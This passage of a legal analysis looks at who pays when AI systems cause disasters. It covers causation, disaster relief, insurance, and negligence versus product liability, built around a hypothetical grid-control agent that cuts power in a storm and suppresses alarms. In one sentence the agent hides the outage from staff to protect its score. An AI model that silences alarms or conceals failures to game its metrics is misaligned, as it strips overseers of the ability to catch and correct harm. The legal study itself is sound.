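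An official finding about the cause does not always end the dispute. In January 2019, state investigators concluded that a private electrical system, not PG&E's equipment, had started the Tubbs Fire of 2017, which killed 22 people. Victims' lawyers disagreed, and the judge in PG&E's bankruptcy allowed a jury trial on the question. PG&E included the Tubbs victims in its settlement before the trial began.

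If a similar rule covered AI agents, property owners in the storm case would still have to prove that the agent had caused their losses, but not that the utility had been careless. The companies would then have good reason to attribute as many outages as possible to fallen lines.

### Public relief, insurance and donations

The cause of a disaster also affects relief money that is available whether or not anyone is found liable. The Stafford Act, the main American law on federal disaster relief, distinguishes a "major disaster" from an "emergency". A major disaster is a natural catastrophe, such as a hurricane or snowstorm, or any fire, flood or explosion, regardless of cause. An emergency can be any event for which the president decides that federal help is needed. Major disasters qualify for more programmes, including money for the permanent repair of public buildings. Federal spending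 on an emergency is normally limited to $5m, though the president can authorise more.

In January 2016 the federal government refused to declare a major disaster over lead in the drinking water of Flint, Michigan, because the contamination was human-made and was not a fire, flood or explosion. It declared an emergency instead. The same distinction has applied to blackouts. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity after a software fault disabled the alarms at an Ohio utility and several power lines failed. The federal government declared emergencies. When much of Texas lost power during a winter storm in February 2021, the government declared a major disaster, although failures in the state's power plants and gas supply had contributed greatly to the outages.

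The storm case looks more like Texas. If the same agent disconnected the same customers in mild weather, those customers might qualify only for the narrower relief. In either case, public aid would not settle who was liable. The Stafford Act lets the government recover its costs from anyone who intentionally caused the disaster, but that provision would not cover carelessness.

Insurance policies also distinguish ordinary losses from acts of war. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, which put its losses at $1.4bn. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Merck's property insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government. In May 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck, holding that the exclusion required military action and did not cover an attack of this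 kind on a civilian company. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court heard the case.

Insurers have since changed their wording. In March 2023 Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, began requiring standalone cyber policies to exclude at least those state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Such a policy might not cover losses from the outage in the storm case if hackers working for a foreign government had manipulated the agent, but it might cover them if the agent had malfunctioned. The insurer, the utility and the victims would all depend on the agent's logs to establish which had happened.

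The cause of a disaster may also affect private donors' willingness to give. In the first of four studies in *Donating to disaster victims* (Zagefka, Noor and colleagues, 2011), 76 adults read about a fictitious storm that had broken an island's dams and threatened its people with famine. Some read that the dams were well built but the storm was unusually strong, and others that the dams were weak because officials had stolen construction funds. Willingness to donate averaged 5.31 out of 7 in the first group and 4.55 in the second, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

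The second study asked 219 students about either the 2004 Asian tsunami or the conflict in Darfur. Students who saw a disaster as human-caused tended to blame the victims more and were less willing to donate, but the two disasters differed in many other ways. The third study gave 115 students £3 each and let them donate any of it to famine victims. The article they read attributed the famine to either drought or armed conflict. Students gave just over £2 on average. The study reported an indirect effect, in which readers of the conflict version donated less because they blamed the victims more and thought the victims were doing less to help themselves.

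The fourth study, with 196 students, directly varied whether the victims were to blame. Actual donations were lower when participants read that the victims of a rebel attack had supported a militia. Whether the victims were trying to help themselves affected how willing participants said they were to donate, but had no significant effect on how much they gave.

These results may not apply to AI disasters. They suggest that people give less to victims of human-caused disasters partly because they blame the victims, and few people would blame a family when its utility's software fails. Donors might still give less for another reason, such as believing the company should pay, but Zagefka and colleagues did not test that.

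### Can an AI system count as a force of nature?

A developer might argue that its model's behaviour was like a natural event, because it emerged from training and nobody chose or predicted it. On this argument, nobody should be liable for the agent's decision to cut supply any more than for the storm.

The act-of-God defence fits this case poorly. People designed the training process, trained the model and gave it control of the grid, so nature was not the sole cause. Errors in general can also be foreseeable even when a particular error is unpredictable. In *Green v. General Petroleum*, a 1928 California case, an oil company made a similar argument after a well blew out. The court rejected it because drillers commonly knew that oil deposits could contain gas under great pressure. AI developers likewise know that their models sometimes behave in unexpected ways, even if they cannot predict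 when.

Courts may also expect more foresight when a precaution is easy. In *Phillips v. United States* (1992), a federal court treated foreseeability as flexible, so that a serious danger with a simple remedy counts as more foreseeable than a slight danger that is hard to prevent. Denying the agent permission to suppress alarms would have been a simple precaution against a serious danger.

A company could similarly claim that the AI system was responsible for its own acts. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. It called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. The committee knew of no defendant that had succeeded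 with this argument.

California barred the argument anyway through AB 316, the 2025 bill that added Section 1714.46 to its Civil Code. The ban covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about what an AI system had done. The legislature amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available (California Legislature, *AB 316*). Under the final text, defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can still present evidence that someone else was at fault (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

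AB 316 therefore changes less than it may seem to. In the storm case, the developer could not defend itself in a California court just by saying that the agent had acted on its own. But it could still argue that a reasonable developer would not have foreseen the failure, that the utility had granted unsafe permissions, or that the storm would have cut off some customers anyway. Victims would still have to prove every element of their claim. In practice, the defense that the AI acted on its own may differ little from the defense that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, and courts have not yet settled how much evidence of autonomy a defendant may use to support the second.

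### When nobody knows whether the cause was natural

An outbreak of disease may be harder to classify than the storm case, where everyone knows there was a storm and can find out that the agent failed. Suppose a new virus kills thousands of people, and some experts suspect that a criminal engineered it with help from an AI model, while others think it spread naturally from animals. The developer may face claims for failing to prevent the misuse if the virus was engineered, but is not liable if it was natural.

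In an ordinary negligence case, victims must show that the developer's model more likely than not contributed to the outbreak, so they lose if the evidence leaves natural and engineered origins equally likely. Even proof that the pathogen was engineered would not show that the criminal had used an AI model, or which one. The developer's records of what users asked could be decisive, but the victims would need to identify the right developer before it deleted the records.

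An Indonesian case shows how much the burden of proof matters. In May 2006 mud began erupting near a gas well that the company Lapindo Brantas was drilling in East Java, two days after an earthquake near Yogyakarta. An Indonesian court accepted that the earthquake had triggered the eruption and did not properly examine the drilling. Faure and colleagues criticise the ruling, citing geologists who compared the earthquake's effect at the site to an adult's footstep and the drilling's effect to the pressure of 10 to 20 elephants. Other scientists blamed the earthquake. Under the American approach, Lapindo would have had to prove that the earthquake was the sole cause, and on this evidence it would probably have failed.

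The same approach would help victims of an outbreak only if they could first connect a defendant to it. Everyone knew that Lapindo was drilling nearby, but a defendant's connection to an outbreak may be disputed, and the dispute can last for years. After anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992, and in 1994 American and Russian researchers showed that most victims had been downwind of a military laboratory. The origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization found that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but said it could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not shared.

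Governments can provide disaster relief before anyone establishes whether the cause was natural or human. By April 2020 the federal government had declared COVID-19 a major disaster in every American state, without determining where the virus came from. A compensation scheme for AI-related outbreaks could also pay victims first and look for a liable party later.

### The whole $10bn or only $8bn?

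If the defendant can prove which losses made up the $2bn that the storm would have caused anyway, it should not have to pay for them, because its conduct made no difference to them. The other $8bn in losses would not have happened without both the storm and the failure. When negligence combines with a natural force to cause a loss, American courts generally hold the defendant liable for all of it. For example, a family whose heating failed might have been safe in mild weather, but the cold would not usually reduce what the defendant owes them.

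The defendant could face claims for the full $10bn if nobody can separate the storm's losses from the rest. In several cases that Faure and colleagues discuss, courts required the defendant to prove how much of the damage its conduct had caused, and held it liable for everything if it could not. Separating the losses would be easy for some customers. If a falling tree had already brought down the only line to a house, the agent's later decision to disconnect that house made no difference. Other customers might have lost power anyway a few hours later, and only detailed grid records could show this. A utility that failed to keep those records could have to pay for the storm's damage as well as the damage it caused itself.

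Ordinary rules of proof can produce the same result. Suppose the agent's failure accounts for 80% of the losses on average, but nobody knows which victims the storm would have harmed anyway. A court might treat each claim as 80% likely to be valid and, since that meets the more-likely-than-not standard, award every victim full compensation, for a total of $10bn. Under proportional liability, which pays each claim according to the probability that the defendant caused the loss, each victim would receive 80% of their loss, and the total would be $8bn.

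| What the court finds | Death, injury and property damage | All losses |
|---|---|---|
| The storm was the sole cause | $0 | $0 |
| The storm's own losses can be separated | $3bn | $8bn |
| They cannot be separated, and the defendant must pay for everything | $4bn | $10bn |

The last column assumes that the defendant is liable for pure economic loss. If claims for that loss fail, the realistic choice is between $3bn and $4bn. If the defendant succeeds in separating out the losses caused by the storm alone, the victims bear those losses, except for whatever their insurance, public relief or charity covers.

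## Factual causation: would the harm have happened without the AI system?

The $8bn that the agent added to the storm's losses is the difference between the losses that night and what they would have been if the agent had worked properly. Courts make a similar comparison in nearly every tort claim. Under the but-for test, conduct is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The claimant has to show that this is more likely than not.

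The test does not specify what the court should imagine being different. When a criminal has used an AI model, the court could ask whether the harm would have happened if the model had not existed, if the developer had kept it behind monitored access instead of letting anyone download it, or if the developer had added a single missing safeguard. The same evidence may prove causation under one of these comparisons but not under another.

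### Choosing the comparison

Two people died in a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one of them alleges that the accused gunman had used ChatGPT to learn how to operate a shotgun and when the cafeteria was busiest (The Decoder, *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had provided only information generally available on the internet, which implies that the gunman would have found the same facts by searching if ChatGPT had not existed. In November 2026 the company asked a federal court to dismiss the amended suits over the shooting (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

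The claims over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 depend on what would have happened if OpenAI had warned the authorities, so the claimants do not have to prove that the attack would have failed without ChatGPT. According to Michigan Public (2026), one complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning". Safety staff allegedly urged managers to notify the authorities, but the managers only deactivated the account, and the shooter opened another. The Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI has said it considered alerting the police but did not. According to Futurism, the claimants argue that local officials could have intervened if OpenAI had warned them.

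That argument holds only if several steps would all have succeeded. Suppose, using invented figures, that the police had a 70% chance of acting on a warning, a 70% chance of then finding legal grounds to intervene, and a 70% chance of stopping the attack by doing so. The chance of all three is about 34%, so the claim would fail even though each step was likely.

In negligence, the claimant compares what happened with what would have happened without the alleged breach. Ramakrishnan explains that a claimant must connect the injury to the aspect of the defendant's conduct that made it unreasonably risky, a requirement that some scholars call "tortious-aspect causation". A claimant who says that a developer should never have released a model therefore considers what would have happened without the release, while one who complains of a missing filter has to show what the filter would have stopped.

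The choice can change the amount at stake in the storm case. Suppose the only careless act was letting the agent suppress alarms, and staff who heard the alarms would have prevented $5bn of the extra losses. The carelessness then caused $5bn of harm, and the other $3bn came from an error that nobody was negligent in failing to prevent.

### The probability of causation

Where nobody can observe what would have happened, statistics may help. Let *p₀* be the chance of harm without the AI system and *p₁* the chance with it. Once the harm has happened, the probability that the system made the difference is:

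probability of causation = (*p₁* − *p₀*) / *p₁*

If 1,000 similar criminals each attempt an attack, and 2% would succeed without the model and 3% with it, then 20 of the 30 successful attacks would have succeeded anyway. The probability that the model made the difference in any one of them is 10/30, or one third, so the victims lose. If only 1% would have succeeded without the model, the probability is 20/30, or two thirds, and the victims can recover everything.

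The formula gives a probability above 50% only when the system more than doubles the risk. Some American courts have applied this rule to drugs and chemicals. In 1995, for example, a federal appeals court required families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk. The absolute increase in risk does not affect the result. A rise from 40% to 60% produces 20 times as many additional attacks as a rise from 2% to 3%, but the probability of causation is one third in both cases.

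The following figures, also invented, apply the formula to one attack that had a 3% chance of success.

| What the court removes | What the attacker would still have had | Chance of success | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Search engines and books | 1% | 67% |
| The unrestricted release | Monitored access to the same model | 2% | 33% |
| The failure to add one filter | The same model with a filter that attackers often evade | 2.7% | 10% |

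Only the first comparison meets the more-likely-than-not standard. A claimant would therefore prefer to argue that the developer was careless to build the model at all, but that is the hardest kind of carelessness to prove.

The formula assumes that people with and without the system are otherwise alike, and that the system never prevents a harm that would have happened without it. If a model's bad advice makes some capable criminals fail, the formula understates how many successful attacks depended on the model. An average can also be a poor guide to one attacker. If chat logs show that he was stuck for months and succeeded the day after a model solved his problem, a court would have much better evidence than any average.

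### What a laboratory trial implies

The most direct evidence on these probabilities for biological misuse comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

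Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Using a statistical model that pooled the evidence from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. With that ratio, the formula gives 1 − 1/1.4, or about 0.29, well short of one half.

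That number is too uncertain for a court to rely on. The 95% credible interval for the ratio runs from 0.74, at which the models would have hindered people, to 2.62, at which the probability of causation would be 62%. Participants in the trial could also switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, none of which had safety classifiers enabled. The result therefore compares access to three companies' models with access to none, and cannot show what one company's model or one missing safeguard contributed.

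The trial used models from mid-2025, and the models' mistakes seem to have caused some of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from a DNA assembly task. The trial had counted 56 participants with models as having requested the right fragments. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Poor hands-on skill therefore explains fewer of the failures than it first seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so later trials could find a larger effect. Better models would not necessarily make it easier to sue a particular developer, because if its rivals improve too, *p₀* rises along with *p₁*, and the developer's own probability of causation may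 fall even as the danger grows.

An attacker would also have to do more than the trial's participants did. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project. An attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials, complete the full tasks as one project and then use the result to cause harm. If a model made each of three independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be 2.9 times as likely to succeed, which gives a probability of causation of 65%. But the trial's estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, and a model may not help with other steps.

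The choice of which outcome to measure matters just as much. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews a study of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That ratio would give 76%, so each side in a lawsuit could find an experiment that supports its case.

### When courts accept weaker proof

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI developers, argues that many negligence claims will fail because victims can't show that the developer's breach caused their injury. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a safety test and its model later injures someone. The victim has to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. This may be impossible to prove if the model is opaque.

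Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the standard of proof when it would shut out a whole class of plausible claims. If a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the customer would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a military hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Nobody could prove that the normal dose would have been safe for her. The court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. EU law also has presumptions of causation for defective products.

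The more flexible approach would help victims most where a safeguard is aimed at exactly the harm that occurred. Alarms, for example, exist to let staff correct errors, so the approach would suit a case where a grid agent had no working alarm. It is less clear what an additional month of general testing would have found. The approach also depends on strong evidence of carelessness. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain made no attempt to rescue a missing sailor whom the crew had last seen more than five hours earlier. The sailor may already have been dead, but the shipowner had to pay full damages.

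### Two causes, each of them enough

The but-for test fails when two causes coincide and either alone would have done all the damage. In 1920 a Minnesota court considered a fire started by a railway engine that had merged with another fire before burning the claimant's property. Whoever started either fire could have argued that the other would have destroyed the property anyway. The court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, a test that became known as "substantial factor". The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* now uses a narrower rule, under which each act counts as a factual cause if it would have been a but-for cause at that time without the other.

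AI agents could meet this condition. For example, one agent might switch off a power line at the moment another shuts down the plant that supplies it. Under the Restatement, the second cause need not involve wrongdoing, so the first agent's command would still count as a cause if ice brought down the line in the same second. But both causes must operate, so if ice had broken the line an hour earlier, the command would have made no difference.

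A developer might argue instead that if its model had refused, the criminal would have used a rival's. The rule about merging fires does not apply here, because the rival's model took no part in the attack. The argument succeeds under a strict reading of the but-for test, but it would let every developer escape liability because its competitors had been just as careless, and courts may well refuse to accept that result.

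### Several models in one attack

An attacker may use one model to find a software flaw and another to write the code that exploits it. If the attack needed both, each is a but-for cause and the ordinary test is enough. The test is harder to apply when two models gave the attacker the same working answer and nobody can tell which one he used.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet that could have come from either gun hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that his shot had not caused the injury, and held both liable for the whole injury because neither could. This rule, called alternative liability, normally applies only if the claimant sues everyone who might have caused the harm, shows that each of them acted wrongfully and exposed the claimant to the risk, and cannot reasonably be expected to prove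 which of them caused it.

Two developers with equally careless safeguards could fit these conditions. Shifting the burden would also make sense, because each developer holds its own logs and may be able to use them to clear itself. But the rule would be harder to apply if one developer had taken reasonable care, or if the attacker might have found the answer in a textbook, because the harm might then have come from a source that wasn't negligent.

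### A model that nobody can identify

Sometimes victims can't even narrow the source down to a few companies. Ramakrishnan notes that victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to show that the attacker used a particular open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. A developer that provides access through its own servers, by contrast, can keep records of use. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer open-weight release, the riskier kind, because it makes causation harder to prove. Under negligence, though, they also face a greater chance that a court will find the release careless.

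Courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Some daughters of women who had taken it developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few families could establish whose pills the mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let claimants sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each company was liable for a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved it could not have made the pills the mother took.

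Market-share liability worked for the drug DES because the pills were interchangeable and equally dangerous, but AI models are neither. Suppose model A has 60% of users and wrongly helps with 1% of dangerous requests, while model B has 10% of users and helps with 50%. If criminals choose models as everyone else does, B is about eight times as likely to have helped an unknown attacker (0.10 × 0.50 against 0.60 × 0.01), but under market-share liability the developer of A would pay six times as much. The gap would be wider if criminals looked for permissive models. Market share is also hard to measure for open-weight models because they are free to download.

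New York's highest court rejected market-share liability for gun manufacturers in 2001, partly because guns are not interchangeable and manufacturers' marketing practices created different risks. AI developers could make a similar argument. Copies of a single open-weight model are interchangeable, but if investigators know that an attacker used that model, they also know who developed it, so the doctrine is not needed.

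### Many small contributions

Suppose thousands of household AI agents all turn up the heating in the same minute and overload a local grid. The grid would still have failed if any one of them had not done so. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), an employee had developed lung disease after inhaling dust from two sources at work, only one of which involved a breach of duty by his employer. Britain's House of Lords ruled for him because the dust from that source had made a material contribution to the disease, meaning more than a negligible one.

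The Restatement reaches a similar result by considering causes in groups. If three people lean on a car and any two could have pushed it off a cliff, each person counts as a cause. But the Restatement also generally excuses someone whose contribution was trivial compared with the others, which would protect the owner of one household agent. If most of the agents run on one developer's model, however, that developer's contribution is their combined effect, which may be large enough to satisfy even the ordinary but-for test.

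### Losing a chance of avoiding harm

An AI system may also fail to prevent a harm that would probably have happened even if the system had worked properly. Medical law has a doctrine for such cases. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor negligently failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer when he had a 37.5% chance of survival, and the man died. Under the ordinary rule, his family would have received nothing for the death, because he would probably have died even with a correct diagnosis. The Massachusetts court treated the lost chance of survival as an injury in itself. The jury had valued the death at $875,000, and the court upheld an award of 37.5% of that amount.

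The lost chance in these cases differs from the probability of causation. If negligence cuts a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 20%, the lost chance is 20 percentage points. But the risk of death rises from 60% to 80%, so if the patient dies, the probability that negligence was the cause is 20/80, or 25%.

A hospital's AI system that misses a tumour would raise the same issue, and doctors have survival statistics they can use to value the chance. But the Massachusetts court limited its ruling to medical negligence, and some American states and the English courts reject the doctrine even in medical cases. The Tumbler Ridge claimants would find the doctrine difficult to use because they are not patients, and because nobody has reliable figures for how often a warning from an AI company leads the police to prevent an attack.

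### Paying in proportion to probability

Proportional liability, the rule that would cut each storm victim's award to 80%, would extend the idea to every uncertain cause, whether the probability of causation was 10% or 90%. The main argument for it concerns deterrence. Before anything has gone wrong, a company that expects to pay for a loss *L* in this way faces an expected cost of:

*p₁* × (*p₁* − *p₀*) / *p₁* × *L* = (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *L*

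This equals the expected harm that its system adds. If a model raises the chance of an attack that would cost $3bn from 2% to 3%, it adds $30m of expected harm, but under the ordinary rule the developer expects to pay nothing. If the model raises the chance from 1% to 3%, it adds $60m, and the developer expects to pay $90m. Under proportional liability, the developer would expect to pay $30m in the first case and $60m in the second. Proportional liability also avoids giving thousands of victims of one attack nothing if the probability that the model caused it is 49%, but full compensation if it is 51%.

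The objection to proportional liability is that defendants would have to pay for harm they probably did not cause. At a probability of one third, the developer would pay $1bn for an attack that would most likely have happened without its model. If the model did cause the attack, the victims would receive only a third of what they were due. Proportional awards are never exactly right in an individual case, and their average error is larger than under the ordinary rule. Here the expected error is about $1.33bn, compared with $1bn if the victims receive nothing. Anyone who thinks damages should correct a wrong between two parties therefore has reason to prefer the ordinary rule, but the case for proportional liability is stronger if the aim is to make developers take the right amount of care.

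Britain has tried a version of proportional liability. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords made employers who had exposed a worker to asbestos pay in proportion to the risk each had created. Some victims went partly unpaid because former employers had become insolvent. Within months, Parliament made each responsible employer liable for the full damages again in cases of mesothelioma, the cancer at issue.

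For AI misuse, the more immediate difficulty is finding a usable number. Even if a court ignored every difference between a laboratory task and a real attack, the interval in the trial by Hong and colleagues would be consistent with any award from nothing to about $1.9bn on a $3bn loss.

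## Grounds of liability in existing law

Even if the victims in the storm case prove that the agent caused $8bn of losses, they need a legal ground for making a particular company pay. In American lawsuits over AI, that ground is usually negligence, product liability or both, since claimants may plead several claims at once. According to an article on Mondaq, claimants in the early cases typically allege that the system was badly designed, that its warnings were inadequate, and that its developer tested or monitored it carelessly.

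A negligence claim depends on how a company behaved, while a product liability claim depends on the condition of what it sold. The utility that ran the agent, or a developer that never sold its model, can therefore be liable for negligence. Product liability generally applies only to businesses that sell or distribute products, but some of them may be liable even if they weren't careless. In American law, neither ground normally covers pure economic loss, so $5bn of the $8bn is largely unrecoverable under either.

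Some victims may also lack a claim for physical harm. During the New York blackout of 1977, a tenant fell on a dark staircase in his apartment building. A jury had already found the electricity company grossly negligent in another case about the same blackout. New York's highest court still held in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) that the company owed the tenant no duty, because its customer for the lighting in the common areas was his landlord. The court wanted to limit the company's liability after a city-wide failure. In a state that followed this ruling, some victims in the storm case would have to rely on claims against the developer or integrator.

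### What reasonable care requires of a developer

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Someone is careless if they leave out a precaution whose burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent.

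Suppose the developer in the storm case could add a check that stops the agent from silencing alarms. The check costs $2m a year and cuts the annual chance of a disaster causing $3bn of physical harm from 0.3% to 0.1%. It prevents 0.2% × $3bn = $6m of expected harm a year, so leaving it out is careless. Extra testing would cost another $3m a year and cut the chance from 0.1% to 0.05%, preventing only $1.5m of expected harm, so a careful developer could skip it. If the court also counted the $5bn of pure economic loss, the testing would prevent 0.05% × $8bn = $4m, and skipping it would be careless. A duty limited to physical harm can therefore lead to too little care when most of the loss is financial.

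Juries rarely have such numbers, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster to within a tenth of a percentage point. Courts therefore also look at what other companies do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have avoided if they had heard the weather forecasts by radio. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court found the owners liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Following custom helps a defendant's case but does not guarantee success. Custom is also a weak guide for frontier AI, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models and their methods change within months.

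Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that lawyers have long struggled to define the standard of care for software developers. It suggests, as one possible compromise, that companies or a standards body could define best practices, and developers who followed them would be safe from liability. Developers would know what they had to do, but this would probably require legislation, because under *The T.J. Hooper* a court can find a whole industry's best practice inadequate.

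A developer's published safety framework may be useful to claimants. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow these frameworks. If a developer promised to run a certain test and then skipped it, the promise shows that it knew about the precaution and considered it affordable. American courts usually treat a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as the legal standard. If internal rules did set the standard, companies with strict rules would face more liability than companies with lax ones, and companies would write weaker rules.

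Under a doctrine called negligence per se, an unexcused violation of a statute establishes carelessness if the legislature designed the statute to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the claimant. In some states, the violation only creates a presumption of carelessness. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and courts have yet to decide whether victims can use a violation in their own lawsuits. A developer that reported the grid failure late would have violated SB 53, but a reporting deadline is not designed to prevent the original outage. A developer that complies with a statute can still be liable, because the statute may require less than reasonable care.

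### What negligence can and cannot do

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the best foundation for governing frontier developers, although most scholars of AI liability have considered it a poor fit and proposed replacing it. His main reason is that foundation models are so general. A rule designed for car parts or employees rests on assumptions that a model may not satisfy, whereas the duty to take reasonable care applies to almost any risky conduct. That duty covers a developer that lets thieves steal a model, releases one for free download, uses one dangerously in its own laboratory, or gives a powerful, defect-free model to someone it should not trust.

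In the Hugging Face break-in, most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not sold to anyone, so a product liability claim over that model would be difficult. A negligence claim would have the advantage of not requiring a sale, though Hugging Face would still have to show a kind of loss that negligence law covers.

Negligence can also take account of benefits to people other than the developer's customers. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers, but it also helps defenders repair those flaws. If a developer had to pay for every attack but received nothing for the attacks its model prevented, it might keep the model from people who would use it well. Under negligence, a jury can count the benefits defenders would lose as part of the burden of restricting access. Ramakrishnan thinks that stricter liability could suppress such benefits. The strength of this objection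 depends partly on how much of a model's value its developer can capture through prices.

He also identifies a "remedial black hole" of harms that clearly seem to deserve compensation but for which existing negligence law provides none, such as when an AI sales agent defrauds a customer or a child suffers severe emotional distress after a chatbot engages in sexualised conversation. The child would get no compensation in negligence because the duty of care is narrow for emotional harm too.

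Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care by borrowing from the law on deliberate wrongs. Developers would have to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person performed them. This duty would help the defrauded customer, but might do little for the businesses that lost $5bn in the storm case. If the agent cut their supply because it misread the grid's condition, its behaviour would resemble an employee's honest mistake. If it hid the outage from staff to protect its score, its behaviour would be closer to deliberate wrongdoing and the businesses would have a stronger claim.

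A second problem is proving that the developer was careless. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the behaviour itself suggests that something went wrong in the developer's work. The family can probably find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury, but the search costs money and the uncertainty lowers the settlement they can expect. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine. Once a claimant showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, the jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

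One proposal is for courts to define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or intentional tort in a human, that violates society's clear expectations of safety, or that contradicts the developer's own intentions. It builds on *res ipsa loquitur*, an old rule that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that does not normally happen without it, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window. The rule fits AI less well, because even careful developers release models that sometimes misbehave in ways they cannot predict. The inference is strongest for gross failures that developers know how to prevent. If courts extended it to every strange output, negligence would come close to strict liability.

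Neither reform would address the harm that models cause even when their developers are careful. In the example above, a developer that takes every precaution the test requires still leaves a 0.1% annual chance of disaster, or $3m of expected physical harm a year, and the victims bear that risk. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger that agents pose to third parties. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would shift that risk to the developer.

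Negligence law also gives developers a reason not to look for risks, although society relies heavily on them to discover the dangers of their models. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that regulators or independent experts must check developers' work before harm occurs.

### When is an AI product defective?

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. Liability is strict, so the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. This category seldom suits AI models, because every copy normally has the same parameters. When a model goes wrong, the fault usually lies in how the developer trained or configured all the copies.

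A design defect affects the whole product line. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the claimant generally must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. The court compares the costs and benefits of the two designs, which, as Hyperdimensional notes, makes the claim more like negligence than its reputation as strict liability suggests. Some states ask instead, or in addition, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California uses both tests. Under its cost-benefit test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

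In the storm case, the claimant might propose the same agent without permission to suppress alarms. This is a good candidate because the change would cost little and experts can test it by rerunning the agent. Proposing a better-trained model would be much harder. Training that makes the agent less willing to disconnect customers might also make it too slow to do so when the grid really is overloaded, which could cause a larger blackout. The claimant would need the developer's data and a lot of computing power to show that the alternative was safer overall.

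The third kind of defect is a failure to warn. A product is defective if it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced its foreseeable risks. If the developer had seen its model silence alarms during testing, it should have told the integrator, who could then have removed the permission. Warning every household on the grid would have been pointless. A warning does not excuse a dangerous design if a reasonable company would have fixed the danger, so a developer cannot excuse such a design just by adding a line to its terms of service saying that models make mistakes.

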